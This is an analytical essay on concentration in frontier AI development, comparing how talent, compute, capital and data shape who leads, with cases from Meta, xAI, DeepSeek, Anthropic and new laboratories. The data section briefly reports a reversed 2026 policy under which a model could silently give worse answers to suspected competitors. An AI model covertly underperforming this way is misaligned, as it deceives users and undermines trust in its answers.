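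Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first model from the new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. Muse Wonder followed in October. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reported that the stronger version of Muse Wonder scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Meta had risen from well behind the leaders to second place on this index in about a year and a half.

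A shortage of chips does not seem to explain Meta's earlier weakness. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI unit used computing power equal to about 1.0 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Anthropic used about 1.2 million, with widely overlapping margins of error, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Yet Anthropic was at or near the top of the rankings in early 2026, when Meta had not yet released anything from its new unit.

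But Meta changed several things over the same period. Griffin reports that it also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and it reorganised its teams. Nobody can observe what Meta's old staff would have built at Prometheus, or what the new staff would have built without it. My best reading would be wrong if the new data centre accounts for most of the result, and public evidence cannot rule that out.

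Hiring may have brought Meta into the leading group, but it did not give Meta a lasting lead. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 on the same index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### xAI without its founders

The experience of Elon Musk's xAI was roughly the opposite. It had a great deal of computing power but lost the people who had built the company. All 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* reported that eight of them had left since January, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pre-training. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from its foundations.

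xAI stayed in the leading group for at least some months after losing founders. On the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, its best model was second in March 2026 with 1,495 points. Anthropic's had 1,503, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). An eight-point gap means that users would prefer Anthropic's model to xAI's about 51% of the time. However, the score is weak evidence of how well the company can do without its founders, because xAI developed the model while most of them were still there.

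Grok 4.6 is a better test, since it came out on 12 August, more than four months after the last founder left. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one index of AI capability, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026). (SpaceX had bought xAI in February, and the combined AI business now goes by SpaceXAI.)

Musk seems to have been less satisfied. That same month he told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind". *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays this account from the news site The Information, which interviewed five anonymous insiders. In November he said that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Opus 5.5 had been available since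 22 September.

xAI's computing power is easy to overstate. Its Colossus 2 site in Memphis was the largest AI data centre in the world in early November 2026, equal to about 1.11 million H100 chips, according to a Russian-language report, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). But the largest site is not the same as the largest total. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, SpaceXAI used the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, a little over a third of OpenAI's 1.74 million and probably the least of five leading American developers. The gap in research compute may have been smaller, because about half of OpenAI's capacity went on serving its customers.

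SpaceX has since rented some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A developer with more chips than its researchers can use well, like A after the 400 departures, would do this, but it might also do so for the income. The $60 billion price of Cursor is also consistent with a shortage of people, although it covered a product and its customers as well as the staff.

The founders' departure coincided with the merger, several restructurings and dozens of other departures. xAI also hired replacements, including two senior leaders from Cursor, and later rewrote much of its training software. Any of these changes could have helped or harmed its models. The 11 founders left behind code and trained colleagues, so xAI kept some of their knowledge. The case is decent evidence that a well-funded developer can survive for half a year after losing prominent researchers, but it only weakly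 supports the claim that one could do without strong researchers altogether.

### DeepSeek and the cost of following

DeepSeek is the opposite case, with skilled researchers and much less compute than the American leaders. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on compute, but figures from the two Chinese developers that did so indicate the size of the gap. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025, Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. OpenAI therefore spent about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax.

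The gap in capability is much smaller than those numbers suggest. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. DeepSeek seems to have narrowed the gap. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the Artificial Analysis index, its V3 model came out in December 2024, almost ten months after the first proprietary model of equal ability, while V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind. The difference is larger on Arena, where DeepSeek's score of 1,424 points in March 2026 implies that users would prefer Anthropic's best model about 61% of the time.

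The production function would imply a longer delay. With equal weights on compute and researchers and an elasticity of 1, a developer with as many researchers as the leader but one twenty-third of its research compute would have a little over a fifth of the leader's research effort. If both tripled their inputs every year, the developer would trail by about 17 months in algorithms, not counting the effect of its smaller training runs.

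Either excellent researchers or copying could explain why the real gap is shorter. A follower can read what others publish, hear rumours, train on a leading model's answers, or work out from the model's behaviour how its makers built it. Even knowing that something is possible saves experiments. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it attributed to either DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

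If copying explained most of it, followers should spend less on exploration and a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not really fit, since it is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to decide the matter.

The difference between following and leading matters more for dominance than the exact cause. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. DeepSeek's record suggests that a skilled team with modest compute can stay only months behind the leader, and the argument for dispersed talent depends on this. It does not show that such a team could overtake the leader, or that it could keep up if leading developers stopped releasing their best models, leaving it less to copy.

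### Scientists and buildings in Germany

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all changed or differed in staff, money and equipment at the same time. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied German universities, where some departments lost mainly people and others mainly facilities, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The Nazi government dismissed scientists in the 1930s, and Allied bombs destroyed university buildings during the Second World War.

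*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) reports that losing scientists to dismissal reduced departments' output far more than losing physical capital to bombing. A 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies), while a 10% loss of physical capital reduced it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted in the long run. Losing star scientists was especially harmful.

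These figures are better evidence of how much people and equipment each contribute to research than of how easily one can replace the other. They do show that intact buildings failed to make up for missing scientists. But they measure the damage where scientists left, and the case for spreading AI talent also depends on there being a benefit where researchers arrive.

Equipment also played a smaller part in most research then than compute does in AI now. Much of it was easy to replace, because universities can buy ordinary laboratory equipment on the open market, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) connect Waldinger's result to this. How easily chips can be replaced depends on the buyer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year, while staff at frontier developers roughly doubled or tripled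 each year. A company with that much money can add chips faster than people, so losing researchers may hurt it for longer than losing chips. A start-up with excellent researchers and little money is likely to find compute harder to get than researchers.

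## Compute, capital and data as sources of concentration

A start-up that wants compute must usually rent it, directly or indirectly, from one of a few very large companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Capital and data are also unevenly spread, and researchers may be drawn to organisations that already have plenty of compute, capital or data. If so, the distribution of talent could be as much a result of concentration as a cause of it.

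### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google leads because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, as well as buying Nvidia's. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

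Ownership of compute is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. Epoch AI's median estimates of use put OpenAI first at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind a close second, with the equivalent of about 1.58 million H100 chips. The estimates for the five leading American developers give a Herfindahl index of about 2,220. Five equal users would score 2,000, and the hypothetical developers A to E, where A has half of all compute, score 3,125. The margins of error are wide, but the leaders seem to use fairly similar amounts of compute.

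Those five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller developers' models and the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, among other things. That leaves some room for newcomers, but OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a combined share of 20% would grow to about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, since chip production might not keep up.

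Chip supply is more concentrated than chip use. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. This overstates Nvidia's share of AI chips because it excludes TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic now uses alongside chips from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

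Small buyers have been finding it harder to rent computing power. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, and cloud providers now often demand multi-year contracts with up to 30% paid upfront, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Some also require a guarantor. One start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed only 120 graphics processors for two months but could not find a suitable contract. Y Combinator responded by setting up a cluster for the start-ups it backs.

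Electricity limits how fast anyone can add chips. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, more than nine times as much as two years earlier and enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. New sites also need grid connections. In June 2026 the American energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Wealthy developers can pay to overcome some of these obstacles. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, which few start-ups could afford.

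### Renting from rivals

Developers that rent compute can lose access to it if the owner favours its own models. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 about Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. OpenAI has since signed with several other providers, including Google and Amazon, so Microsoft has less leverage over it.

Anthropic also had to ask competitors for computing capacity in 2026, when demand for its coding product outgrew its own supply. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, agreed to lease it more than 300 megawatts in a deal worth up to $45 billion. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Meta, which considered the request but decided against it for the time being. Meta may just have needed the chips itself. But a developer that relies on its rivals for compute is in a weak position if they agree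 to stop supplying it.

Relying on compute owned by other companies makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to gain a dominant advantage. The owner could cut off a developer that became dangerous, or a government could order the owner to. This check doesn't apply to Google, which designs its own chips, owns its data centres and trains its own models.

Researchers can pursue some projects without working for the companies that own the compute. Anna Goldie left DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence and found about as much compute elsewhere as Google had offered her to stay, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Andrew Dai left Google to work on visual reasoning after concluding that he could not get enough compute for it there. His start-up, Elorian, looks for researchers who are used to working with limited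 resources.

A frontier model is much harder to build this way. Ricursive has raised $335 million in total. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is $335 million about every two and a half days.

### High fixed costs and low marginal costs

A frontier model is expensive to develop but cheap to serve to one more customer. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, leaving about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue. It spent at least another $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

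To see why this favours large developers, suppose five developers, A to E, each spend $10 billion a year on developing models, however many customers they have. Serving customers costs another 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The market is worth $60 billion, of which A takes half and each rival an eighth.

| Billions of dollars a year | A | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| Cost of serving customers | 4.5 | 1.1 |
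| Cost of development | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Profit or loss | 15.5 | −3.6 |

A makes a large profit, while every rival loses money on the same technology. If B and C merged and kept all their customers, they would pay for development only once and make about $2.8 billion. The likely result is fewer developers, even if A does nothing to harm the others.

In this example, a developer needs about $11.8 billion in revenue to break even, so the market could support five developers of equal size. That number would fall to three if development costs tripled but the market only doubled, and would stay at five if both tripled. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would grow faster.

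Anthropic's accounts suggest that revenue has recently grown faster than research and development costs. Its revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its research and development costs were about five times as high. But one company can grow by taking customers from others, so the market as a whole probably grew more slowly than Anthropic. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

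### Where the money comes from

The world is on course to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, nearly 1% of global output. Alphabet alone plans to invest up to $200 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

Anthropic has made very long commitments for compute because it has no advertising business like Alphabet's to pay for it. In November 2026 it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of this runs until 2045, but $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

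These commitments are a barrier to newcomers, who would struggle to get anyone to accept similar promises. They are also a risk for Anthropic. Reuters reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of an earlier, smaller total whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers, however, can leave whenever they like, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A developer with large fixed bills and customers who can easily leave can lose its position quickly if its next model disappoints.

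Competition among suppliers helps more than one developer raise money. Banks and investors are financing a company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Analyst Gil Luria thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia. Chipmakers also have good reason to keep several developers in business, because a single surviving customer could dictate prices.

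Attempts to stop investors from funding competitors have had limited success. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its new investors, including Nvidia, not fund its rivals. Two years later, Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft were among the business partners planning to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Several developers are therefore receiving money, but increasingly from a handful of companies with stakes in more than one of them.

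Well-known researchers can also raise money on their reputations, as the founders of new laboratories do, but usually not enough to match commitments of this size until they have a product that sells.

### How much advantage data gives

Developers use several kinds of data, and they differ in how easily a newcomer can get them.

Public text gives established developers a modest advantage. Anyone can read the open web, but Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Developers that copied those pages before the blocks may still have them, while newcomers need permission to collect them.

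**Licensed and private data** favour companies with money or large platforms. A publisher can license the same archive to several developers, so unless the contract is exclusive, the advantage goes to any developer that can pay. Google can train on YouTube, Meta on Facebook and Instagram, and xAI on X, and each can refuse others access. Anthropic owns no comparable platform, yet its models have led the rankings, so such data cannot be essential for language models. It may matter more for video models.

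User feedback could produce a loop in which more users lead to a better model, which attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this a real effect but not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that laggards can benefit more from extra data than leaders if its value falls fast enough. For example, if each doubling of feedback improves a model by the same amount, a company with 800 million rated conversations needs another 800 million for the next improvement, while a company with 100 million needs only another 100 million. Recent history also suggests that the loop is weak. OpenAI had by far the largest market share at the end of 2023, and presumably the most feedback, but it lost its clear technological lead within a year.

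**Training environments** are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score, such as a programming project with automatic tests. Like model-generated training text, they let a developer replace scarce data with compute. This benefits companies that have plenty of chips but little data, though not start-ups that lack both. Good environments also depend on the engineers who design them. Because those engineers can build similar ones for a new employer, this is probably the kind of data advantage that moves most easily with people.

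Newcomers can also train on a leading model's answers, but the model's developer can interfere. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. The company reversed course after researchers criticised the policy, according to Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

Data seems to be a weaker source of concentration than compute or capital, and money can make up for much of what a developer lacks.

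### Will the market tip?

A market tips when one company, or a very small group, pulls so far ahead that the others give up. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with search engines, social networks and other digital platforms, where years of costly competition often ended this way. They identify four forces behind tipping on those platforms:

- Economies of scale and scope, because a large company spreads its fixed costs over more customers and more uses.
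- Network effects, because people join a social network that their friends already use.
- Data feedback loops, because users help to improve the service.
- Inertia, because people rarely switch from a product they know.

Economies of scale are at least as strong in AI as on earlier platforms. Network effects are much weaker, since ChatGPT doesn't become more useful to one person when another joins. Korinek and Vipra expect inertia to protect a dominant developer, but business customers seem willing to switch developers. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links this to a period when its models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others. Its revenue still rose by almost half in three months.

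Korinek and Vipra add a fifth force, a feedback loop in which better internal models speed up work on the next model. This loop could become much stronger than the other four forces if AI systems took over most research.

Several developers still compete, and the lead keeps changing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each held the top position on the main user-voted leaderboard in 2024. By late 2026, Anthropic led a different ranking, and Meta had risen from well behind to second. This is good evidence that the market has not yet tipped to one developer, but weaker evidence that it won't, because digital platforms also competed fiercely for a long time before their markets tipped.

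Profit margins may be a better warning sign than rankings. In 2024, leading developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models, which is what economists expect when rivals sell near-identical products. Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after paying to run its models in the first half of 2025, but 85% a year later. Weaker competition could explain the increase, but so could a shortage of compute. Anthropic says customers want more than its compute can supply, which would give it little reason to cut prices. It did cut prices in September 2026, which makes weaker competition a less convincing explanation.

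Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could lead to concentration even if the market doesn't tip towards a single dominant firm. Google makes chips, rents out data centres, trains models and builds them into Gmail and its search engine. It could restrict rival developers' access to compute or favour its own model in its products. Korinek and Vipra also note benefits, such as lower prices when separate companies no longer each add a profit margin.

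So far Google has found it profitable to rent computing power to its rivals. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which had a contracted backlog of more than $460 billion in spring 2026. Google would have much less reason to continue if it thought that whoever built the most advanced AI first would dominate everyone else, because rental income could not make up for a rival building it first.

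### Compute and the departure of Noam Shazeer

Compute, capital and talent can reinforce one another. Compute attracts researchers, their results attract customers and investors, and the money buys more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed contracts for several more gigawatts of capacity. But each cycle takes time, partly because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A rival may release its next model before a newly formed team gets a large cluster.

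Researchers' accounts support the first step of the loop. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that some people work on language models to get chips, even if their real interests are elsewhere. Google also offered Goldie more compute when she was about to leave, but she preferred the freedom to run her own company.

Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI is the most prominent recent case. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). He left Google to found the start-up Character.AI, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and some of his team back. He received much of the credit for Gemini's progress against ChatGPT, according to The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI*. Less than two years after his return,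 he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He announced his move to OpenAI soon afterwards.

The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cut contributed to his decision. He has not named compute as his reason in the reports of his departure, and OpenAI could also offer him shares ahead of its stock-market listing.

If compute did matter, the case goes against the simplest version of the loop, because Google lost him even though it owned more AI compute than any other company. Researchers care about the compute they can use themselves, and at Google they compete for chips with cloud customers, the search engine and the next version of Gemini. Dai said that Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run in 2024.

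A leading developer that concentrates on one product may unintentionally spread talent to its rivals. Suppose A, one of the five developers, has half of all compute and gives four-fifths of it to a flagship model with a team of 200. That leaves 10% of the world's compute for its other 400 researchers. Each of them has a fifth as much as a researcher at B, where 100 people share 12.5%, so they would gain from moving even though A has four times as much compute as B.

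### Is the distribution of talent a cause or a symptom?

An organisation can acquire talent and compute in either order. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before raising the money for compute, while Meta already had the chips when it hired the researchers it lacked. Inflection had talented founders but still ended up making a hiring deal with Microsoft, partly because of the rising cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic is also unusually successful, and many teams that left a large developer never came close to matching it.

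A small model helps show what the answer depends on. Suppose 400 of A's researchers again spread evenly across its rivals, while A at first keeps half of all compute. With equal weights on compute and researchers and an elasticity of substitution of 1, A's research effort falls from about 4.9 times a rival's to twice. In each later year, researchers move until each organisation's share of researchers matches its share of compute the year before.

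If A keeps half of all compute whatever happens, it attracts people back until its research effort is four times a rival's, the same ratio it would have reached without the departures. The distribution of talent is then a result of the distribution of compute, and changing where people work has only a temporary effect.

If investors instead divide compute each year in proportion to the previous year's research effort, the departures have a lasting effect. A's effort settles at about 2.5 times a rival's, compared with 4.6 times if nobody had left. The distribution of talent then also affects concentration, because the rivals' better results bring them more compute, which helps them keep their new staff.

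Real developers fall between these cases. Alphabet can keep paying for compute from its other businesses even if its models fall behind for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on investors and customers who respond to results. Spreading researchers is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect on the balance among developers that depend on outside money than on the position of the largest technology companies. Enough researchers would also have to leave, and investors would have to be patient enough, for new teams to show results before their money ran out.

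### Public compute and a research commons

Governments could try to weaken the loop by giving researchers compute outside the leading companies. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants a research commons that pools compute, advanced models and staff from universities, companies and public bodies. He wants top researchers to be able to work at the frontier without joining one of a few private developers. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest developers' budgets.

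OpenAI plans to spend about as much on compute in 2026 as the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside for the domestic semiconductor industry over several years, which was more than $50 billion. The European Chips Act has €43 billion, and a recent Chinese state fund has $47.5 billion. These programmes mostly support chip manufacturing, so very little of the money would give AI researchers compute for training models.

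A commons with $1 billion a year for compute would have 2% of OpenAI's compute budget. If OpenAI again spends about half its compute budget on research and development, as it did in 2025, it will spend roughly $5.6 million for each of the 4,500 employees it had in March 2026. The commons could provide that much for only about 180 people. Many OpenAI employees aren't researchers, so its spending per researcher is higher, and the commons could match that for even fewer people.

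The same $1 billion is more than four times what Z.ai, a smaller developer, spent on research and development compute in a year. A commons could therefore support a team some way behind the leaders, along with safety research and unusual designs that companies neglect. Konwinski hopes that scarcity would encourage such designs. But if the commons published them, the leaders could use them too, with far more compute. Publishing them could speed up everyone's progress without narrowing the leaders' lead.

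Regulation could cost governments much less than matching private spending. Korinek and Vipra suggest making it easier for customers to switch providers, requiring developers to disclose research results, and giving antitrust authorities stronger powers to block acquisitions. They also consider rules against discrimination between customers, like those for electricity companies. Of these measures, disclosure would most directly affect developers' leads over their rivals, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities. Rules on sharing data can conflict with privacy law.

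A non-discrimination rule for cloud companies would address the problem that Anthropic faced when it had to ask rivals for capacity. It would help a start-up less while chips are scarce, because equal terms could still mean a five-year contract with 30% paid upfront.

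## What happens when researchers change employers

Researchers take their know-how with them when they change employers, while the developer they leave keeps its data centres. A developer could therefore employ most of the leading researchers and own most of the chips, yet still fail to keep a long lead because people who know its methods keep leaving.

### Movement without dispersal

Suppose 60 of A's 600 researchers leave every year, 15 for each of its four rivals, and 15 researchers from each rival move to A. A still employs 600 researchers and the Herfindahl index stays at 4,000, but B hires 15 people a year who have seen A's work from the inside.

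A finding reaches B sooner if more people at A know about it. If 120 do, three of them move to B in an average year, and B waits about four months for the first. B might then need two months to rebuild the method and three to train a model with it, for a total of nine months. If A tells only 30 people, the average wait is 16 months and the total is 21. Secrecy also hurts A, since its other 570 researchers cannot build on the finding.

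These numbers are invented, but they show how turnover and secrecy can determine how long a lead lasts even when no organisation's share of researchers changes. Share prices fit the idea that researchers' movement matters separately from headcount. Li and colleagues found that a firm one standard deviation more central in the network of AI job moves was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after they accounted for the size of its AI workforce.

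### What a researcher takes along

The researcher from the beginning found a way for a model to handle long documents with less computing power. If she moves from A to B, her most portable knowledge is that the method works at large scale. B can then skip many of the small experiments that A needed to find this out. She also remembers which variants failed, which may be even more valuable because developers use most of their research and development compute for things other than final training runs.

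She has to leave A's code, training data and experiment logs behind, and she won't be able to recreate all of them from memory. Some of her results may not hold at B. A method tuned for Google's chips may need reworking for Nvidia's, and settings that suit a model of one size can fail on a larger one. B also has only a quarter of A's compute, so she may have to wait to test her new version at full scale.

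Knowledge of specific results can lose its value within months. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), in September 2024. Several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had rebuilt the method about two weeks after the announcement. Someone who left OpenAI a year later would have had little new to tell another employer about the basic idea. Judgement about which experiments are worth running probably stays useful much longer, though it is much harder to measure.

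### Evidence from semiconductors and Silicon Valley

Economists call this kind of transfer "learning by hiring", and much of the evidence comes from patents. In the 2003 paper *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu used patent citations to test whether engineers who left American semiconductor firms for foreign ones took knowledge with them. Transfer was more likely when the new employer relied less on its own past technology and when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's existing expertise. If AI works the same way, a newcomer should learn more from a hire than an established developer with settled methods. But patents are a poor guide to AI know-how, because developers prefer to keep much of it secret.

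The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that employment law helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster along Route 128 near Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a rival for some time after they leave, but California did not. Engineers in California could take what they knew to a competitor or a start-up, so each firm lost some secrets but the region innovated faster.

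Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). College-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Mobility was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests state law played some role. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so weak non-competes alone are not enough to make people change jobs more often. The comparison also doesn't measure what people taught their new employers.

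Frequent moves can help leaders at least as much as followers. In the example above, A hires from all four rivals every year and learns what each knows, while B learns only from A. Real researchers move in both directions. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, which has much less compute, but well-funded developers also hire from poorer ones and from universities. Rich developers have an advantage in hiring because they can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

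### Anthropic and the laboratories that came after it

Anthropic is the clearest case of researchers leaving a lab to found a lasting frontier rival. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had led research there; Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time; and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws. The company raised $124 million in May 2021 and released its first Claude model in March 2023. A year later, a little over three years after the founders left OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the main user-voted leaderboard.

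It is hard to say how much of this success came from know-how. OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper and the scaling laws, so anyone could read the main results. But very few people had trained a model of that size, and several of them were now at Anthropic. The company also raised billions of dollars, including from Google and Amazon, and the know-how would have been of limited use without that money.

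Many researchers have since tried something similar. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, an essay by the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, treats OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a team can reach the frontier from scratch. It counts more than 40 new laboratories, or neolabs, which raised $40 billion in three years. As an investor, the firm has reasons to be enthusiastic, and The Economist's count is lower. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that count as 29 laboratories founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

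A large part of the money went to Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has reportedly raised $8 billion. If The Economist's $23 billion total includes all of that, the other 28 laboratories received an average of about $540 million each. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 amounts to $23 billion about every six weeks.

Anthropic began with less money than many of these laboratories, but frontier training runs cost far less then. If their cost had tripled every year from 2021 to 2026, roughly the pace before 2024, the equivalent of Anthropic's first $124 million would now be about $30 billion, more than all 29 laboratories have raised. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic raised much more before it caught up, but it suggests that a team with the same talent would find it harder to catch up today.

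Some of the new laboratories are taking a different path. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that many top researchers think models like ChatGPT have reached a dead end, and that investors are funding alternatives. Flapping Airplanes, led by a 25-year-old on leave from his doctorate, is looking for ways to train models with less data and compute. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and later another $1 billion, still without a product (Ámbito's *Neolabs*). A more efficient training method could bring a small laboratory to the frontier, at least until the leaders adopted it too.

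New laboratories can also lose their founders. Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion. It then lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025 and two more founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI three months later, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Low (2026). In the same article, the investor Ashu Garg predicted that the vast majority of new laboratories would never do more than make small improvements to what others already offer. Thinking Machines has at least released a product, a tool for customising models.

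### Hiring deals

Large companies can also hire a start-up's key staff all at once and pay to license its technology, while the start-up stays legally independent. Google made such a hiring deal in 2024 to get Noam Shazeer back from Character.AI. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a licence from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers. The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* lists similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Meta and Scale AI.

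The effect on concentration depends on who does the hiring. Google was already at the frontier, so its deals brought more know-how to one of the leaders. Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models when it hired Inflection's team. That deal ended a small developer's attempt to compete at the frontier but improved Microsoft's chances of becoming an independent developer. Such deals may not keep people for long, as Shazeer's later move to OpenAI shows.

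Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the Microsoft deal first, opening an investigation on 16 July 2024 and clearing the deal on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). The CMA's *Full text decision* concluded that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and that this counted as a merger, but that it was unlikely to reduce competition substantially. The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the people who develop it are the core of the business. Its *Summary of phase 1 decision* therefore leaves open the possibility of reviewing a team hire even when the buyer takes no other assets. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had never before considered a deal of this kind.

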